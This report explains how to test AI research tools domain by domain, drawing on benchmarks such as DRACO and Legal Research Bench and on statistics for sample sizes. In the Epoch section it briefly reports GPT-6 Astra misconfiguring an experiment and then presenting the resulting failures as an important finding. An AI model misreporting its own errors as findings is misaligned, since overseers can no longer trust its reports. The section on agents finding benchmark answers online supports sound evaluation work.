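A developer should test each domain separately, because a tool can be reliable on medical questions and unreliable on economic ones. The test has seven steps, shown here for the medical questions put to an invented tool:

| Step | Invented example |
|---|---|
| 1. State the intended use and the tolerable error | Hospital doctors use the tool for background reading, and fewer than 1% of its claims may be wrong |
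| 2. Sample real queries and add rare, dangerous ones | 60 queries from the logs, plus 20 about drug doses in pregnancy |
| 3. Fix the reference standard and the comparator | Specialists write down what each answer needs, and doctors using PubMed answer the same questions |
| 4. Mark blind | The markers don't know whether the tool or a doctor wrote an answer |
| 5. Report each domain with an interval | 2% of claims are wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9% to 4.2% |
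| 6. Retest after every change | The developer replaces the language model or updates the index of papers |
| 7. Publish failures | The developer announces that the tool missed its 1% limit in medicine |

The developer should write down the error limits before the test, since afterwards it would be tempting to pick limits that the tool meets. A developer usually needs more than one limit, because it might accept errors in 1% of claims but serious errors in only 0.1%. The developer should also tell users which uses it hasn't tested, such as questions about children.

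### DRACO and the sampling of real questions

Query logs are the best source of test questions because they record what people ask. Perplexity, which sells a deep research agent, used its own logs to build *DRACO* (2026), a set of 100 tasks in ten domains, including finance, law and medicine.

Perplexity started with 1,000 difficult English queries from September and October 2025. It counted a query as difficult if the user seemed unhappy afterwards or had given the previous answer a thumbs-down. A language model removed personal details, made the queries more specific and widened their scope. It then dropped any that were too easy or had no clear criteria for success. The company drew the final 100 to match the mix of domains among its users.

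The rewriting changed some queries substantially. One user's notes on the industrial automation market became a request about Saudi Arabia between 2015 and 2025, including the value of contracts that Siemens and ABB had won there. Twenty-six experts helped write the rubrics, which have an average of 39 criteria. If Perplexity's agent scored above 90% on a task, the experts had to revise it, which happened with about 45% of the tasks.

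DRACO's scores therefore don't show how often these products fail in ordinary use. A developer who wants to know that should draw queries at random, at most one per user, and keep a separate set of hard queries.

Perplexity's agent came first with 70.5%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with web search (59.8%) and Gemini Deep Research (59.0%). Some of the company's choices made the test harder for its own agent, such as starting with queries that had left its users unhappy. Others may have helped it, such as rewriting the queries in a way that added the kind of detail associated with successful results on Perplexity's own product.

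The domain results are much less certain than they look. The published margin of 0.3 points covers only repeated marking of the same answers, and the paper's averages are consistent with six tasks each in law and medicine. If scores on individual medical tasks had a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% confidence interval for a six-task average would extend about 21 points either side, while Perplexity's lead in medicine was 8 points. Because both systems answered the same tasks, the difference between them may be more precise than either score, but six tasks are still too few to choose a product for a hospital.

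The scores also depend on the judge. Perplexity's agent scored 70.5% with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 50.4% with GPT-5.2. All three judges ranked the top four systems in the same order, but if a developer had required a score of at least 70%, the agent would have failed only under GPT-5.2.

A random sample will contain few rare, dangerous questions, so the developer should add some deliberately and then weight the results. Suppose that questions about doses in pregnancy make up 1% of real use but 20 of the 80 test questions. If the tool fails on 3 of the 60 ordinary questions and 4 of the 20 dangerous ones, its raw failure rate is 8.8%. The estimate for real use is

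0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 20% ≈ 5.2%

The developer should publish the 20% as well, because the average almost hides it.

### Legal Research Bench and all-or-nothing marking

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from the AI benchmarking company Vals AI, tested 13 language models that could search the web and a database of court decisions. Fifteen practising attorneys wrote and reviewed 413 questions on US law, each with a reference answer, a list of sources and a rubric. Where the law might change, the question specifies a date, so its reference answer and rubric don't go out of date.

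An answer passes only if it meets every criterion in the rubric and all its links are valid. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed on 42.9% of questions and scored 85.4% with partial credit. The rubrics average 9.4 criteria, and a model with an independent 85.4% chance of meeting each one would meet all of them about 23% of the time (0.854^9.4). The actual pass rate is higher, which suggests that the missed criteria are concentrated in some of the answers.

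Many of the failures were serious. The models missed at least one of the most heavily weighted criteria, such as the central legal conclusion, on 29.5% of questions. In another 4.3% of runs, the answer met the whole rubric but failed the link check.

All-or-nothing marking suits a lawyer who will act on the whole answer, but it is too harsh for a reader who wants a list of cases to look up, since one missing detail can fail an answer. A developer can report a partial-credit score as well, because readers who see only one score may get a very different impression. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.8% for legal deep research in a test by the publisher Thomson Reuters, which Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) report in *Thomson*. That test differed from the all-or-nothing test in its questions as well as its scoring.

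Pass rates varied widely between areas of law, averaging 44.2% across the models in health law and 14.9% in family law. The test had only 45 family law questions, so the best model's 24.4% there is consistent with a true rate between about 14% and 39%. Difficulty also affected pass rates, which were 20.4% on questions that required the models to reconcile several, sometimes conflicting, authorities and 29.9% on the rest. A developer should therefore sample by difficulty within each domain, because a change in the share of hard questions could otherwise look like a change in the tool's performance.

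The attorneys also checked the LLM judge, GPT-5.4. Three of them marked 341 criteria in 45 answers, and GPT-5.4 marked the same ones. It agreed with the attorneys' majority verdict 87.4% of the time, while pairs of attorneys agreed with each other 83.4% of the time. A majority verdict is easier to match than one person's, so this doesn't show that GPT-5.4 was better than an attorney. It wrongly passed 5.6% of the criteria and wrongly failed 7.0%, so its errors partly cancelled out in the average.

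A developer can do the same check in each domain and use the results to correct the judge's scores. Whoever marks the answers shouldn't know which system wrote each one, so the developer should put them in random order, with the same layout and reference style.

*Legal Research Bench* doesn't compare the models with attorneys working on the same questions. A developer should include such a comparison, because users need to know whether the tool is better than what they do now. A 5% error rate could be an improvement for a team whose own rate is 8%, but not for one whose rate is 1%.

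### When agents find the answers online

An agent that searches the web may find the test it is being given. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked for this on six sets of medical questions by searching the agents' logs for links to the benchmark, pages with the question, and pages with both the question and its answer.

On MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, Tongyi Deep Research found a page with the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions. It answered 97.5% of one group of these questions correctly, compared with 87.3% of all the questions. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions.

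Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4%. This increase is small compared with the number of leaks, probably because the agents would have answered many of the questions with leaked answers correctly anyway. The estimate assumes that these questions were no easier than the others.

Private questions are the best protection against the tool finding the test online. Drozdov and colleagues published only five of their 413 questions. A developer that has to use public questions can block the pages that contain them and search the logs for any pages it missed. It shouldn't block every page that answers a question, because the tool is meant to find sources such as guidelines. A test based on a finished systematic review needs particular care because the review's reference list is the answer key.

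### How many claims are enough?

Suppose that the tool makes no errors in *n* independent claims. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The 3 is −ln(0.05), rounded, and the approximation is good once *n* is above about 30. A developer therefore needs about 300 claims without an error to show that the error rate is under 1%.

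Good tools will often fail such a test. A tool with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of making no mistakes in 300 claims. If the developer checks about 1,950 claims instead, it can allow up to 12 errors and still show that the rate is under 1%. The 0.5% tool would pass this larger test about 80% of the time.

Claims from the same report aren't usually independent. The design effect measures how many times more claims the developer needs as a result:

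design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × correlation

Here *m* is the number of claims marked in each report. The correlation is 0 if an error in one claim reveals nothing about the others in the report, and 1 if they are always all right or all wrong. With 40 claims per report and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9. The developer needs 300 × 4.9 = 1,470 claims, or about 37 reports in each domain. The number rises quickly with the correlation:

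| Correlation within reports | Design effect | Reports needed, with 40 claims each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 37 |
| 0.3 | 12.7 | 96 |
| 1 | 40 | 300 |

These numbers are approximate because the formula describes the uncertainty of an average, while the chance of seeing no errors also depends on how the errors cluster. For a correlation of 0.1, the formula's answer is close to the worst case. At that correlation, if 1% of claims are wrong, at least 7.6% of reports contain an error, whatever the pattern of errors. The chance of 37 reports without an error is then at most 0.924³⁷, or about 5.3%, and 38 reports would bring it below 5%.

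The developer can estimate the design effect from a pilot. If 5% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, the error rates of 40-claim reports will have a standard deviation of about 3.4 percentage points. If the standard deviation in the pilot is 7.6 points instead, the variance is about 4.9 times as large, and that ratio is the estimated design effect.

Marking a few claims in each of many reports usually takes less work. With ten randomly chosen claims per report and the same correlation, the design effect is only 1.9. The developer then needs 570 claims from 57 reports instead of 1,470 claims from 37.

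### Applying the results to another user

Suppose that the developer marks ten claims in each of 60 reports per domain. With a design effect of 1.9, the 600 claims provide about as much information as 316 independent ones:

| Domain (invented example) | Wrong claims | Error rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 12 of 600 | 2% | 0.9% to 4.2% |
| Climate science | 30 of 600 | 5% | 3.1% to 8.0% |
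| Economics | 60 of 600 | 10% | 7.2% to 13.8% |

A user with a different case mix can work out an error rate from this table:

user's error rate = sum of (share of the user's questions × error rate in that domain)

If the developer's current users ask 70% of their questions about medicine, 10% about climate science and 20% about economics, their error rate is 3.9%. A team at a bank that asks 30% about climate science and 70% about economics should expect

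0.30 × 5% + 0.70 × 10% = 8.5%

To get the margin of error, the team multiplies each domain's share by its standard error, squares the results, adds them, takes the square root and multiplies by 1.96. The standard errors are about 1.2 points for climate science and 1.7 for economics, so the margin is about 2.4 points.

Reweighting works only if the bank's questions within each domain resemble the ones in the test. If the developer tested the assistant on questions about published statistics and the bank wants forecasts, the 10% for economics doesn't apply. Reweighting also can't supply a figure for a domain that nobody tested.

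### Small domains

Some domains will have too few questions for a useful interval. The developer can then combine a domain's own result with the average for similar domains:

estimate = *w* × domain's own error rate + (1 − *w*) × average for similar domains

*w* = variance between domains ÷ (variance between domains + sampling variance)

Suppose that the average error rate across medical specialties is 8%, and that the specialties' true rates have a standard deviation of 4 points. In rheumatology, the tool gets 4 of 20 independent claims wrong, or 20%. A sample that small has a standard error of about 6 points, so *w* is 16 ÷ (16 + 36), or 0.31, and the estimated error rate for rheumatology is about 12%. With 100 errors in 500 claims, the standard error would be about 1.2 points, *w* would be 0.92 and the estimate would be 19%.

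Pooling results across domains helps when the domains are alike and the samples are small, but it can be dangerous when one domain is different. In the study by Elhassan and colleagues, for example, pooling a handful of electrocardiogram questions with the other specialties would have made the models look far safer than they were. The developer should therefore publish each domain's count next to the pooled estimate, and shouldn't pool domains that require different skills.

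### Retesting and publishing failures

A new language model can change every answer, and a new index can change which papers the tool finds, so the developer should repeat the test after either change. Using the same questions makes small differences in accuracy easier to detect. Suppose two versions answer the same 300 questions. The new version gets 6 right that the old one got wrong, but 18 wrong that the old one got right. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 2% of the time, so the new version is probably worse.

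Developers may tune a tool to questions they use repeatedly, even without meaning to. They should hold some questions back, test on them only occasionally, and replace old questions with new queries from the logs. Drozdov and colleagues split their private questions into 200 for validation and 208 for testing.

Retesting also gives a tool more chances to pass by luck. A tool with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 claims without an error. If the developer tests a new version every month, and none is any better, there is a 46% chance of at least one clean result within a year. Readers who saw only that result would be misled. The developer should publish every test, with the date, the version, the domains in which the tool missed its limits and examples of the worst errors.

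### Could a benchmark index replace these tests?

A developer could choose a model by its score on general benchmarks instead of testing models in its own domain. The research group Epoch AI combines many such benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI also gives models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grades the output by the standards it sets for employees.

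In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on the index. But on Epoch's own tasks, Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task.

Even the higher score doesn't mean that Fable could do 82% of the work alone. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that a score of 65% in the October version of the test still meant a failed task, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. A reader who checked only whether the report matched the data would probably have missed the mistake.

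The October test had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If the November test was about as small, the size of the gap is uncertain. The other model may also do better on different work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in 11 domains, although it did badly at software engineering. An index is a reasonable way to choose which models to test, but it can't show which is best for a particular job.

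### How the procedure compares with RAISE

The main published guidance for literature tools is RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis). Cochrane describes it as three papers, which cover recommendations for everyone involved in evidence synthesis, guidance on building and evaluating tools, and guidance on choosing and using them. Cochrane and three other organisations that support systematic reviews have endorsed its aims. Their position is that review authors may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour of the review, and that developers should make sure their tools follow RAISE (Flemyng, 2025).

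*Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, by Flemyng and Lenkewitz, explains what to check when choosing a tool. These checks overlap heavily with the seven steps. Users should ask whether the tool's purpose matches their task, whether the test data match their field, whether the developer kept training and test data apart, and whether performance could change over time. RAISE also covers matters an accuracy test leaves out, such as cost, user training, copyright and conflicts of interest.

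RAISE leaves the acceptable error rate to the user. Flemyng and Lenkewitz advise users to consider the effect of errors and the amount of human oversight. The seven steps require the developer to state a limit on the error rate, which users can compare with their own.

The two also differ on who should do the testing. Flemyng and Lenkewitz advise users to consider rejecting a tool if its performance claims rest only on the developer's own validation. By that standard, a developer could follow all seven steps and still not have done enough. The developer could hire outsiders to do the marking or help them run their own tests. Elicit offers teams free use of its product and advice on getting good results if they compare it with human research assistants or another AI product and publish their findings. The advice could make a test fairer to Elicit, but it may produce better results than an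 ordinary user would get.

### Objections from developers

A citation check costs much less than writing a legal question. The attorneys spent about four hours on each question in *Legal Research Bench*, or roughly 1,650 hours in total, and few start-ups could afford that in ten domains. At the rate Hirsch and colleagues paid, nearly $6 per check, marking 570 claims would cost about $3,300 per domain, though specialists would charge more and finding omissions would take extra time. A developer that can't afford to test every domain can start with those where errors do the most harm, and tell users which ones it hasn't tested.

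Developers may also say that their users' questions are confidential, since a query could identify a patient or reveal an unpublished idea. Perplexity had software rewrite the queries before any person saw them, but software may miss an identifying detail, and rewriting can change the question. For sensitive domains, asking users for permission or having specialists write new questions with the same mix of topics and difficulty would be safer. The developer can keep the questions private and still publish the error rates. An outside auditor could check the private questions so that readers don't have to take the developer's word.

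The objection about speed is harder to answer, because models change every few months and a careful test may describe a product that no longer exists. But the questions and reference standards can be reused on new models fairly cheaply. At the average costs that Drozdov and colleagues report, putting all 413 questions to Claude Opus 4.8 would cost about $1,200, and to GPT-5.5 about $3,000. An LLM judge could mark the new answers, with people checking a sample.

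A developer could run a short test before each release and a full one after major changes. If it can't finish the full test in time, it could let hospitals and other high-stakes users stay on the last version that passed. Those users would get improvements later, but the published error rates would still describe the tool they were using.
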